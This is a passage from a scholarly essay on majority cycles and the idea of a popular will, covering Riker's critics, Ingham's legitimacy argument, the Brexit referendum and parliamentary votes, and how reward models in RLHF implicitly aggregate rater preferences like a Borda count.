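This is good evidence that discussion can lead people to disagree along a single line, but a higher share of single-peaked rankings doesn't guarantee a consistent majority. Among 100 voters, suppose 49 rank the school-aid options N, P, B, another 49 rank them P, B, N, and two rank them B, N, P. Ninety-eight per cent are single-peaked on the same line, yet N beats P by 51 to 49, P beats B by 98 to 2, and B beats N by 51 to 49. Mackie, who wants to defend voting without relying on discussion, adds that deliberation may not do enough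 to prevent cycles and that other things may suppress them as well or better. The low rates of cycles in ordinary elections support him, because most of those voters never attended anything like a deliberative poll.

### Lopsided majorities

Caplan thinks public opinion shows that the worry about majority cycles is unfounded. In his post on Bet On It, he doubts that anyone seriously disputes the popularity of the minimum wage and drug prohibition. He would like to believe that the popularity of Social Security, the American public pension, is meaningless, but he concludes that people really do want it. He also reports that later research found political opinion to be roughly one-dimensional, which would make cycles unlikely.

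He is right about a choice between keeping a programme and abolishing it. If 80 per cent prefer to keep it, no agenda or commonly used voting rule makes abolition the people's wish. An option that more than half the voters rank first also cannot be part of a cycle, however many rivals it has.

A large majority on one comparison doesn't settle the others. The school-aid majorities were large and still formed a cycle. In a three-way cycle, only the smallest majority has to be two thirds or less. People may overwhelmingly want to keep Social Security, while majority preferences form a cycle over whether to pay for it with higher taxes, lower benefits or more borrowing. An official would then have a clear instruction to preserve the programme, but might not have one on how to keep it solvent.

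The claim about one dimension also has important exceptions. Clinton and Meirowitz needed a second dimension, for civil rights, to describe the House of the 1950s, because Democrats who agreed about spending split over race. Powell's amendment divided them along that line.

### What the counts leave out

Candidates are easier to rank consistently than policies. A ballot lists perhaps five people, most with party labels that place them between left and right. A budget has countless versions, and on some questions about money a cycle is certain. If three districts divide $90 million by majority vote and each wants as much as it can get, any division can be defeated by another that gives two districts more and the third less.

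| Division, in millions | Who prefers it to the division before |
|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | Starting point |
| 45, 45, 0 | Districts 1 and 2 |
| 70, 0, 20 | Districts 1 and 3 |
| 30, 30, 30 | Districts 2 and 3 |

However the money is divided among the three districts, two of them can gain by taking some from the third. Mackie acknowledges that in disputes of this kind his central region is no longer small and covers roughly the whole range of members' favourites. He points out that some legislatures still reach stable settlements by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness. The ballots from Minneapolis and Scotland provide no evidence of how often this happens.

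The counts also cover only the options put before the voters. Dowding remarks that the person we most want in office is rarely on the ballot, so nearly all of us vote tactically nearly every time. Parties choose nominees, and donors and rivals persuade other potential candidates not to run. A consistent majority ranking of the remaining candidates doesn't show that majorities would rank the full list consistently. The same is true in a legislature, where leaders can keep an awkward alternative from reaching the floor. A ballot with only two answers, like the one in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, can't record a cycle, however people would rank the different ways of carrying out the winning answer.

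## Whether the argument survives if cycles are rare, 2006 to 2024

If majority cycles are rare in ordinary elections, Riker's critics may seem to be right. In 2006, Dowding thought Mackie had answered Riker's historical claims better than his theoretical ones. Dowding distinguished two claims that a populist, in Riker's sense, might make. The strong claim is that one voting rule correctly represents what the people want. The weak claim is that several rules are acceptable, and that the winner under whichever rule a country adopts counts as the people's choice.

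Riker used Arrow's theorem against the strong claim and the danger of manipulation against the weak one. Mackie's historical work supports the weak claim, because if politicians seldom manage to rig an agenda, citizens can usually trust the results of their voting rule. His work does little for the strong claim, because checking which of Malkevitch's five winners is correct would itself require a rule. Under the weak claim, Malkevitch's 55 voters want A if they have adopted plurality and D if they have adopted the Borda count, so their will depends partly on their election law.

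Mackie prefers the Borda count, and Dowding tests his defence of it on a case in which a caterer will serve only one drink at a university reception. Five guests from the business school rank beer first and coffee second. Four theologians, all teetotal, rank coffee first and beer last. Majority voting selects beer, which leaves the theologians with nothing to drink. With six drinks on the list, the Borda count selects coffee, and Mackie thinks it does so by using relevant information that majority voting ignores.

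Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians put them in the last four places.

| Drinks on the list | Points for coffee | Points for beer | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 40 | 25 | Coffee |
| Ten, with honest rankings | 56 | 61 | Beer |
| Ten, with the theologians falsely ranking beer last | 56 | 45 | Coffee |

The theologians object to beer as much as before, but coffee no longer wins when the list of drinks is longer. The Borda count depends on how many drinks lie between two others on a ballot, which is a poor guide to how much anyone cares. An organiser who wants alcohol can get it by lengthening the list, unless the theologians notice and vote tactically. Dowding sympathises with the theologians, but he would protect them with a special right instead of claiming that the general will was on their side.

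### A fair election without a legitimate winner

In 2018, Ingham argued that Riker's opponents could be right that cycles are rare and still lose the argument. His target is a populist principle of legitimacy, which says that an election outcome is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. He restates it more precisely as the claim that an outcome is legitimate only if the people consider no other feasible outcome better. It would be strange to call an outcome someone's will if that person preferred another available outcome.

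The principle has to cover hypothetical cases as well as actual elections. A populist who calls a government legitimate because the people prefer it also means that it would have been illegitimate if they had preferred the opposition. That is a claim about a hypothetical case, so the populist cannot dismiss other cases just because they are hypothetical.

Ingham imagines an election among a left-wing candidate A, a moderate B and a right-wing candidate C. Everyone votes, and the count is honest. The voters are well informed, hold decent views, discuss them seriously and vote sincerely. They fall into three camps of about equal size, which rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. B wins under the Borda count, but one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and yet another prefers C to A.

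If "the people prefer" means "a majority prefers", B's victory is illegitimate, and so would A's or C's have been. Ingham finds this absurd because he thinks an outcome is illegitimate only if some person behaved badly or some institution is at fault, and here neither is true. Even one unlikely case like this refutes the principle, just as a far-fetched story about a runaway trolley can refute a principle of ethics.

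Philosophers sometimes object to imagined cases, but usually because the cases are too bizarre to judge, such as a world of people with two hundred limbs. Ingham's election is only improbable. Its oddest feature is the third camp, which ranks the moderate last, and surveys find real voters with such rankings. An electorate made up entirely of model citizens is just as improbable, but it is easy to imagine.

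Ingham thinks it makes no difference whether votes express judgments about the common good, because majorities can form the same cycle when they judge which candidate would serve it best. This argument works against a populist who defines the general will by what majorities judge. It works less well against Joshua Cohen, who could say that there is a right answer whatever majorities think and that these voters have failed to find it.

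### Requiring more than a majority

A populist might say that the people prefer one outcome to another only when a large share of them do. Suppose the required number is q out of n voters. Ingham uses a result from the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks to show that a cycle is possible whenever the number of options, k, satisfies

k ≥ 1 / (1 − q/n).

The cycle follows the same pattern as the earlier one with four people and four options, but with k equal groups of voters instead of single people. Each option beats the next with the votes of all but one group, a share of (k − 1)/k, so the options form a cycle if that share is at least q/n. A rule that requires three quarters of the voters can cycle with four options, and one that requires nine tenths can cycle with ten.

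Only a unanimity requirement avoids this problem. But if the people prefer one option to another only when everyone does, then all three school-aid laws satisfy the principle, because each has some supporters against each rival. The principle would rule out very little, and an official could not use it to choose among them.

The result applies to any definition on which the people's preference between two options depends only on how many citizens strictly prefer each, and gaining supporters never makes an option do worse. A populist who wants to avoid the result has to reject one of these requirements or narrow the principle.

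### How a populist might reply

One possible reply is that the people sometimes have no will. Ingham answers that this doesn't rescue the principle, since no outcome can express a will that doesn't exist. His example would not rule out a more modest principle, which requires an outcome to match the people's will when they have one and only a fair procedure when they don't.

The modest principle has awkward results, however. In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but Bob Kiss won the lawful count. The principle implies that Kiss was an illegitimate mayor, but that the same victory under the same rules would have been legitimate if majority preferences had formed a cycle. Once a populist accepts that a fair procedure can be enough to make a winner legitimate, it is hard to explain why it was not enough in Burlington.

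The populist could instead restrict the principle to electorates whose preferences don't form cycles. Ingham considers this arbitrary unless there is some reason for it besides the rarity of cycles. He points out that a large electorate probably contains at least a few people with every possible ranking of a short list of candidates. Discussion could change how many people hold each ranking, which could in theory create a cycle in the same electorate. People need democracy because they disagree, and he sees no reason why a principle of legitimacy should stop applying after such a discussion.

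Arrow, who thought a social optimum required similar values, might have accepted the restriction. A determined populist could also accept the conclusion and say that a people so divided cannot govern itself legitimately. Ingham's argument has little force against someone who doesn't share his intuition about the fair election, though most people who believe in democracy probably share it.

The last reply defines the people's will by the Borda count, which always puts at least one option at the top. Ingham concedes that his example then fails, but he objects to the definition. A statement about whether the people prefer beer to coffee should describe how individuals compare the two. Under the Borda count, its truth can also depend on where they rank gin, just as the school-aid result depended on where voters ranked a third option. Ingham thinks calling the result "the popular will" would be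 false advertising.

This objection is stronger against the Borda count as a definition of the people's will than as a voting rule. A university can have good reasons to choose drinks by points, and a caterer who serves the winner does nothing wrong. But if coffee overtook beer only because some guests had moved gin down their lists, the caterer would be wrong to say that the guests, as a group, had changed their minds about beer.

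### What an official needs

An official carrying out a single order doesn't seem to need a principle that holds in every possible case. A minister whose king has clearly decided on peace can sign the treaty without knowing what he would do if the king were undecided. An official who maintains a pension that a large majority wants to keep is in the same position. Ingham's argument doesn't show that such an official is mistaken.

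But officials don't know in advance which orders they will receive. Anyone who creates an office with a duty to carry out the people's will has to say what it should do when no such will exists, or leave that decision to the official. These instructions need to cover only the situations the office might plausibly face, so it matters how often cycles occur. Ingham accepts that their frequency also matters for worries about the practical effects of voting.

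The official also has to recognise which situation he is in, and he can't do that from a long period of stable policy alone. In his 2013 paper, Ingham distinguished a cycle in majority preferences from a government that keeps changing course. Mackie had cited laboratory groups that reached stable decisions as evidence against the theorems about cycles. Ingham replied that the experimenters had given the participants preferences that formed a cycle, to see what they would do. The stable decisions therefore showed that a group can settle on a policy even though a majority prefers something else.

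In an ordinary election, an official can reasonably presume that a Condorcet winner exists, but not that this candidate took office. He has much less reason to presume that a Condorcet winner exists among the possible versions of a budget that can be divided in many ways. If he is to obey in both cases, he needs a reason other than a single popular will. Riker's liberal interpretation offers one, which is that voters can remove whoever gave the order, and more recent writers have proposed others.

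### Reasons in place of a will

Patty and Penn (2014) argue in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* that Riker and his critics both misread Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies to any attempt to combine several rankings, including rankings by different goals. In two cases about partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, US Supreme Court justices and plaintiffs proposed at least six tests of a fair map. Some tests concerned the shape of districts, and others concerned whether a majority of votes would produce a majority of seats. A map can pass one test and fail another. In 2004 a plurality of the justices concluded that courts had no usable standard for such claims.

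A state must still have some map, since failing to choose a new one leaves the old one in place. Patty and Penn make this point generally in the chapter *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*: even a decision procedure that does nothing has a result, because the existing policy stays in force. They therefore ask what could make a choice legitimate when no option is clearly best. Their answer is a justification that starts from a stated principle, shows how each step in the decision follows from it, and explains why the other options were rejected. They prove that some choice can always be justified in this way, though not every choice can.

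If Congress took majority preference as its principle in the invented school-aid vote, it could justify choosing no aid by explaining that most voters preferred it to aid for public schools, and that it had ruled out aid to both kinds of school because most voters preferred aid for public schools alone. It could justify either of the other two laws in a similar way. It could not defend a fourth option that every voter ranked last in this way.

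An obedient official would have to do more than follow the text. An agency deciding whether the school-aid law covers kindergartens would look for the reasons behind the law, choose the reading that fits them, and publish its own reasoning when it acts. American courts already demand something similar, since they judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. *The Possible Dream*, Nou's review of the book, finds the theory most persuasive when it deals with agencies.

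The main weakness of *Social Choice and Legitimacy* is that it offers no guidance on what the principles should be. It can show whether a map follows from a preference for compact districts, but not whether compactness matters more than matching seats to votes. Whoever picks the principle therefore has much the same power as whoever picks a voting rule. An official who asks for reasons can catch a muddled or unexplained order, but he cannot object on that basis to one that follows from a principle most citizens would reject.

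### Control by many majorities

Ingham also wanted to replace the idea of a popular will, but he thought the power to remove officials was not enough. In his 2013 paper he described a country where anyone may run for office but only members of a privileged class do. These members all agree on policy and don't mind losing office, but most people outside the class disagree with their policies. Voters can remove any official, but the replacement will have the same views. Under Riker's liberal interpretation, nothing about this arrangement is undemocratic, even though the voters have no control over policy.

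In *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019), Ingham argues that citizens can control their leaders without sharing a will, because several overlapping majorities can have control at once. In the example of three districts dividing $90 million, suppose the mayor would drop any plan if two districts threatened to vote against him over it. Each pair of districts then has control, since control depends on what the mayor would do if that pair united. Any two pairs have a district in common, so they cannot unite behind rival demands at the same time.

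An official who accepted this account would obey the mayor as long as majorities could still make the mayor change course. He would also have to report honestly what the government was doing, refuse to help the mayor escape the next election, and avoid making policies needlessly hard to reverse. The account is little help in deciding what the school-aid law means for kindergartens. The agency could choose either reading, provided it chose openly and changed its decision when new instructions came.

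Control of this kind depends on what would happen if a majority united, which an official can seldom observe. Majorities can also be easy to divide. If districts 1 and 2 each demand $45 million, the mayor can offer $60 million to district 1 and $30 million to district 3, and both will prefer his offer. Ingham's *Social Choice and Popular Control* presents a model in which majorities keep control even when officials do nothing except redistribute. The model shows that such control is possible, but an official would need evidence that the voters he serves have it.

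### Officials as trustees

Jackson, whose 2024 article divides the transmission belt into four fictions, proposes that agencies act as trustees. In a trust, someone with authority appoints a trustee to look after the interests of a beneficiary, who may be unable to act alone. Congress appoints a US agency as trustee by statute, and the beneficiary is the public or some part of it, including children and people not yet born.

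This changes what the official owes to whoever gives the orders. If a parent sets up a trust for a child and then tells the trustee to put the money into the parent's pyramid scheme, the trustee should refuse. Jackson thinks an agency should likewise reject instructions that don't serve the public. The Environmental Protection Agency should resist politicians who want it to abandon its work, and an attorney general should refuse a president's order to help overturn an election. An education department might even cancel student debt under an emergency law if lobbyists had blocked every bill on the subject.

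A trustee must stay within the authority the statute gives, take proper care, avoid serving itself, and honestly believe that its actions benefit the public. The school-aid agency would therefore ask which reading of the law was better for the public it serves and worry much less about what Congress intended. It would not need the public to have a single will, because people can have interests without agreeing on what they are.

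Jackson admits that the duty is vague, that many readers will find it paternalistic, and that colonial rulers used similar language to justify themselves. She considers the vagueness an advantage because it leaves citizens free to argue about the public interest, through elections and by objecting to agencies' proposals. But these arguments have to end in a decision. In the budget dispute, lawmakers were divided among borrowing, cutting spending and raising taxes, and a finance ministry could honestly believe that any of the three was best for the public. The trustee's duty would permit any of them, so the ministry would choose according to its own opinion.

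The same duty could protect both an official who refuses to help steal an election and one who obstructs a lawful policy because he sincerely thinks it harmful. Jackson limits the duty by accepting that lawmakers can undo the environmental agency's policy with a new statute. But that statute might harm the public as much as the pressure the agency rightly resisted. If the agency must obey it anyway, the reason must be the legislature's authority, which the duty to serve the public's interests does not explain.

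## Carrying out the Brexit vote, 2016 to 2020

Officials usually have to infer what the people want from elections and statutes, but in the 2016 referendum British voters said directly whether the United Kingdom should "remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union". On 23 June, 17.4 million people (51.9 per cent) voted to leave and 16.1 million (48.1 per cent) voted to remain.

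The government had sent every household a leaflet promising to implement whatever voters decided. The morning after the vote, Prime Minister David Cameron announced that he would resign and called the will of the British people "an instruction that must be delivered". In November the High Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving, and the *Daily Mail* printed pictures of the three judges under the headline "Enemies of the People".

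The vote itself could not produce a majority cycle because the ballot had only two options. If the instruction was only to leave the EU, a majority of those who voted had given it.

### Several ways to leave

A country can leave the EU and keep many of its ties to it. British politicians argued mainly about four policies:

- *No deal*: the UK leaves without an agreement.
- *The negotiated agreement*: a treaty settles money, citizens' rights and the Irish border, and a separate political declaration outlines future relations.
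- *A customs union*: the UK and the EU charge no tariffs on each other's goods and the same tariffs on goods from elsewhere.
- *Single-market membership*: the UK keeps the EU's common rules on goods and services and the free movement of workers, as Norway does from outside the EU.

Observers disagreed about which form of Brexit the campaign had offered. The blog post *Brexit and the Condorcet Paradox* (2017) describes the campaign as a contest between Remain and a "soft" Brexit, which would keep close ties such as the single market. But *What do the people really want* (2016), which the London School of Economics published eight days before the vote, reports that Vote Leave had ruled out Norway's arrangement because polls suggested it would lose to Remain.

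The LSE article also predicted a cycle if Leave won, in which majorities would prefer a clean break to Remain, Remain to the Norway option, and the Norway option to a clean break. Andersson (2022), in *Status Quo Bias and Hidden Condorcet Cycles in Binary Referendums*, thinks a cycle quite likely existed, but in the opposite direction, with majorities preferring a soft exit to Remain, Remain to a hard exit, and a hard exit to a soft one. Both accounts fit the referendum result because nobody recorded which kind of exit the Leave voters had in mind.

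Some voters may not have had a particular form of Brexit in mind. Hobolt and Leeper (2017), in *The British are indifferent about many aspects of Brexit*, asked people to judge whole packages of negotiating outcomes. They found that the public was largely indifferent about many aspects of the negotiations, but that Leave and Remain voters disagreed sharply about several others.

### Weale's objection and the reply

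The British political theorist Albert Weale used the referendum in *The Will of the People* (2018) to argue that the popular will is a myth. He argued that when a choice involves more than two alternatives, it is often unclear what a majority favours. A government then has to interpret the result, so appeals to the people's will strengthen ministers instead of the people.

Supporters of Brexit could reply that the vote was a clear instruction to leave, even though it did not specify what form leaving should take. On this view, Parliament and the government had to settle the details but could no longer choose to stay in the EU.

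Whether this reply works depends on the Leave voters' second choices. Suppose 48 of 100 voters want to remain, 26 want a soft Brexit but prefer remaining to a hard one, and 26 want a hard Brexit but prefer remaining to a soft one. If each Leave voter expects to get the form they favour, Leave wins by 52 to 48. But Remain would beat either form by 74 to 26, so it is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle, even though Remain loses the referendum in this example.

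If all 52 Leave voters prefer both forms of Brexit to staying, each form beats Remain by 52 to 48. In that case the reply is sound, and officials know to rule out Remain but not which form of Brexit to choose.

### What Parliament rejected

Theresa May, Cameron's successor, reached a withdrawal agreement with the EU in November 2018. MPs rejected it by 432 to 202 on 15 January 2019 and by 391 to 242 on 12 March, according to the House of Commons' *Motions Relating to the United Kingdom’s Withdrawal* (2019). The next day they voted by 321 to 278 against leaving without an agreement, according to *UK Withdrawal from the European Union* (2019), from the vote-tracking site TheyWorkForYou. On 29 March they rejected May's agreement a third time, by 344 to 286.

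Backbenchers led by the Conservative MP Oliver Letwin had meanwhile taken control of the Commons timetable. They arranged non-binding "indicative votes" that might reveal a plan with majority support. The Speaker chose eight of sixteen proposals for 27 March and four of eight for 1 April. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit* (2019) and *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019) give these tallies, with votes in favour first.

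| Proposal | 27 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Another referendum, to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Common Market 2.0 (single market and a customs arrangement) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Cancelling Brexit if needed to avoid no deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |
| Labour's plan | 237–307 | – |
| No deal | 160–400 | – |
| Temporary trade arrangements if there was no agreement | 139–422 | – |
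| Single market without a customs union | 65–377 | – |

TheyWorkForYou's *EU Withdrawal and Future Relationship Votes* (2019) records 265 votes for a customs union and 271 against on 27 March. On 1 April the proposal would have passed if two of its opponents had changed sides.

A majority rejected every proposal, but this isn't evidence of a cycle, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't show which of two rejected plans an MP thinks is worse. If MPs split into three equal groups, one voting only for May's deal, one only for a customs union and one only for another referendum, every option loses by two to one, whatever the MPs' second choices are.

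| Group's favourite | Second choice, case 1 | Second choice, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| May's deal | Customs union | Customs union |
| Customs union | Referendum | Referendum |
| Referendum | May's deal | Customs union |

In case 1, majorities prefer the deal to the customs union, the customs union to the referendum, and the referendum to the deal. In case 2, a majority prefers the customs union to each of the other two. The yes-or-no votes are the same in both cases, so they can't show which case holds. VoxEU's *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* sets out the information that such votes leave out when the choice is among the deal, no deal and Remain. Comparing each pair by majority vote has eight possible combinations of results. Six of them rank the three options, and the other two produce a cycle like the one in case 1.

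The votes were also a poor guide to what MPs wanted. May's deal was not among the options, and Garnier (2019) told his constituents in *Indicative Votes* that he had cast his votes to support it. ConservativeHome (2019) reported that some supporters of Common Market 2.0 and of another referendum had voted against each other's proposals. The cabinet abstained on 27 March. All 35 Scottish National Party MPs also abstained in the customs union vote, which failed by only a few votes.

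Some of the proposals were also compatible with each other. A referendum is a way of deciding, and it could have followed any deal. In the debate on 29 March, the attorney general, Geoffrey Cox, argued that every negotiated exit would require the withdrawal agreement (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2019). An MP could therefore have supported both the agreement and a customs union.

The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour suggests a different reading, in which each proposal was put to a vote against the status quo and lost. This describes the procedure fairly, but without further action the UK would have left with no deal on 12 April, which MPs had just rejected by 400 to 160. Many of the MPs voting no must have expected another chance to choose, and they got one when the EU agreed to postpone the exit.

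Sayer (2019), in *What They Don't Want*, tried to infer MPs' rankings of the options from the first round. He placed the options on a line from no deal to cancelling Brexit, estimated each MP's favourite point from their votes, and assumed that preferences were single-peaked. His results suggested that the government would have done better with a softer policy. They can't be used to test for cycles, because assuming single-peaked preferences rules cycles out. Sayer noticed that the line fitted the Democratic Unionist Party poorly, probably because its MPs cared most about the Irish border.

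### What voters wanted when they ranked the options

In November 2018 the polling company YouGov asked over 20,000 people to rank Remain, May's deal and no deal. Eggers (2021), in *A diagram for analyzing ordinal voting systems*, reports that 46.2 per cent put Remain first, so 53.8 per cent put one of the two forms of leaving first. Yet Remain led the deal head to head by 50.1 to 49.9, and his figures imply that Remain beat no deal by 52 to 48.

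The survey therefore came close to the invented case of the 100 voters. A majority wanted to leave, but neither form of leaving had a majority over staying. Staying and the deal were effectively tied, since even a perfectly random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. There was no cycle, because the deal easily beat no deal.

A survey for University College London (UCL) added the option of a softer Brexit, with a customs union, single-market membership or both. YouGov questioned 5,513 people in Great Britain between 22 and 26 March 2019, according to What UK Thinks, a website that collects polls. The percentages below come from that website's *In order of what you want to happen, how would you rank*, which has a page for each outcome.

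| Outcome | Ranked first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain | 46 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Softer Brexit | 14 | 52 | 30 | 5 |
| May's deal | 14 | 28 | 46 | 12 |
| No deal | 27 | 15 | 18 | 41 |

Pagel explains in *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit* that the softer Brexit won every one-to-one comparison, though it beat Remain only narrowly. Remain beat the other two options, and no deal lost to everything, so majority preferences formed a consistent ranking. The Borda count also favours the softer Brexit, with about 176 points per 100 voters against Remain's 157. But if each round eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, the softer Brexit goes out first and Remain narrowly beats no deal in the last round.

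In June 2019 another poll repeated the three-way question from November. Eggers found that fewer people now ranked May's deal first, but more ranked it second. The deal became the Condorcet winner, while Remain still won under the rule that first eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. An LSE article from January 2019 reports that the deal was also the Condorcet winner in a Deltapoll survey.

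None of these surveys found a cycle, which is evidence against both predicted cycles. Andersson's simulations also suggest that the kind of cycle he describes is rare. He places voters' favourite options on a line, which would normally rule out cycles, and then adds a reluctance to leave that only a large enough change can overcome. Even one voter's preferences can then form a cycle, because the voter can prefer a soft exit to a hard one, a hard exit to staying, and staying to a soft exit. With such voters included, a cycle appeared in only about one per cent of simulated referendums.

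The surveys are weaker evidence of what the people wanted in 2016 because they came more than two years after the vote, when opinions had changed. In HuffPost's *With No-Deal Now Leavers' Preferred Brexit Outcome*, UCL researchers reported that 53 per cent of Leave voters now ranked no deal first. The researchers thought the campaign had not even considered that option. The leading option also changed with the survey date and the options listed. An official who followed the Condorcet winner would have had no clear instruction in November, but would have pursued a softer Brexit in March and Theresa May's deal in June.

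He would also have needed to know whose rankings counted. If the referendum had settled that the UK would leave and only Leave voters could choose how, the March survey pointed to no deal, which more than half of them ranked first. If everyone could choose among the three forms of leaving, it pointed to the softer Brexit. The wording of the ballot paper doesn't favour either view.

### What obedient officials could do

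British civil servants work for the government of the day, and Cameron's government had not told most departments to prepare for a Leave vote. The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called this gross negligence in July 2016. Because officials had followed the government's lead, they had little ready when they were told to carry out the result.

Before ministers chose a form of Brexit, officials could compare the options, hire trade negotiators and find out what other governments might accept, while continuing to apply EU law. But they couldn't draft a negotiating position without a decision on whether to ask for a customs union. Sayer recalls that for a long time the government offered little more than "Brexit means Brexit".

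Officials would have affected the outcome even by waiting. If nobody had acted before the government gave the EU formal notice on 29 March 2017, the UK would have remained a member, defeating the instruction to leave. Once notice was given, the UK would have left two years later without a deal, the most disruptive form of leaving, unless someone secured an agreement, a postponement or a cancellation.

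Civil servants trying to choose a form of Brexit by interpreting the vote could have reached different recommendations. An official who followed only the words on the ballot paper could have recommended Norway's arrangement, which ends EU membership and changes relatively little else. The 2016 LSE article argued that Parliament and officials could take this course without obviously defying the electorate. An official who looked to Vote Leave's campaign on immigration would have rejected Norway's arrangement because it keeps free movement. Both could honestly say they were carrying out the people's decision, but each would have added a rule for interpreting it.

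In January 2017, Theresa May announced that the UK would leave the single market and would not remain a full member of the customs union. From then on, officials worked on the version of Brexit she had chosen. The EU also shaped it, because any agreement needed the EU's consent. MPs later refused to approve the agreement she negotiated.

In 2019 Theresa May's successor, Boris Johnson, negotiated a revised agreement and called an election. The Conservatives won 365 of the 650 seats with 43.6 per cent of the vote, while parties that promised another referendum won slightly more than half of the vote. People choose parties for many reasons, so this doesn't show that most voters wanted another referendum. Parliament approved Johnson's agreement, and the UK left the EU on 31 January 2020.

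The officials who carried out Brexit could truthfully say that a majority had voted to leave. If asked why the UK was also leaving the single market and the customs union, they could name the ministers and MPs who had decided that and point out that voters had just had a chance to remove them.

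## Computing a collective preference by machine, 2023 to 2026

In the referendum, British voters chose to leave the EU but not how to leave, so politicians had to decide how. Some researchers have asked whether software could help answer such questions by collecting citizens' views and computing what they want as a group. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country. They ask whether a government that acted on machine summaries of the public's wishes might be more democratic than an elected one.

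A machine that computes a collective preference would still need an aggregation rule. Developers of language models already use one, though few of them set out to choose a voting method.

### How pooled comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it with human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read a prompt and two possible outputs, and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any output. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often without drifting too far from its original behaviour.

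The standard reward model assumes that if outputs y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), a rater prefers y with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a probability of 88 per cent.

The reward model gives each output one score for everybody. It has no information about who made each choice, so if some raters want blunt answers and others want gentle ones, it treats their disagreement as random error around a shared standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when there is no shared standard, the method ranks the outputs by their Borda counts, given unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each output.

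This happens because training raises an output's score when it wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers the score when it wins less often. The process settles when the two rates agree for every output y:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of raters who prefer y to z,

where both averages run over outputs z drawn from the pool that raters compare. The right-hand side is a rescaled Borda count, because a Borda ballot gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count means a higher score.

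### Seven voters and the choice of outputs

Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

A majority ranks option a first, but b wins the Borda count with 9 points to 8 for a and 4 for c.

Suppose the seven voters are raters, and a, b and c are three answers to the same prompt. If they compare every pair equally often, b gets the highest score, about 0.2 above a. The next stage of training can enlarge this small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(k × r(y)), where r(y) is the output's score and k measures how strongly the developers push the model toward high scores. With k at 20, a model that initially gave a and b equally often would end up giving b nearly 60 times as often as a, although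 four of the seven raters prefer a.

The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Against c, b wins six sevenths of the time and a wins four sevenths, so comparisons with c help b. Comparisons with a and b help a. If s is the share of the pool that consists of versions of c, b scores higher than a only when

(2/7) × s > (1/14) × (1 − s), which means s > 1/5.

Language models often produce several wordings of the same answer. Suppose raters consider different wordings equally good.

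| Pool of outputs | Share of c | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each answer | 1/3 | b |
| Three versions of a, three of b, one of c | 1/7 | a |
| The same pool with a second version of c | 1/4 | b |

No one's preferences change between the rows, but adding another wording of the least popular answer moves the top score from a to b. Whoever fills the pool therefore acts as an agenda setter. They may not know it, because a language model usually generates the outputs and the developer may have chosen only how many to sample.

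Even cleaning the data before training can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' split choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The method then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which puts answer *a* first in every row of the table that has one version of each answer.

### What better rules can repair

Researchers have found remedies for several of these faults. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues deal with reworded answers by giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others, so adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. But somebody must decide how to measure similarity, and two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be similar on one measure and very different on another.

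In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues identified a more basic fault, showing that a simple linear reward model can score one output above another that every rater prefers. This can happen when a model cannot adjust each score separately. Real reward models compute all their scores from one set of parameters, so a change that improves the fit for one comparison can worsen it for another. Common comparisons, and those between very different outputs, then have the most influence.

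Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, looked for ways to prevent this. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters, and assume that each principle corresponds to a direction in the space where a model represents outputs. More flexible reward models did not solve the problem, which can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of fixed width. The remedy is to choose comparisons that cover all directions evenly and are all the same length. Linear reward models then respect unanimity, provided that at least two voters differ.

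Even with such data, the reward model can contradict majority preferences that form a consistent ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure this is a defect. If 51 per cent of the votes favour one option and 49 per cent another, strict majority consistency requires the model to ignore the 49 per cent, and a developer might reasonably prefer something in between.

### What the comparisons cannot reveal

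Like a ranking, a choice between two outputs shows little about how much a rater cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit can be lost because this information is missing. They assume that each output gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that users pick the more beneficial output with probability σ(β × gap), which rises with the gap in benefit between the two outputs. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers.

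Take β = 5, and suppose one fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from output a and 0 from any other. The remaining four fifths get 0 from output a and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group chooses output a in 99 per cent of its comparisons and the second in 38 per cent, so output a wins almost exactly half overall. The other outputs also win half of their comparisons with each other. The data therefore show almost no difference between the outputs, although output a gives an average benefit of 0.2 and the others only 0.08.

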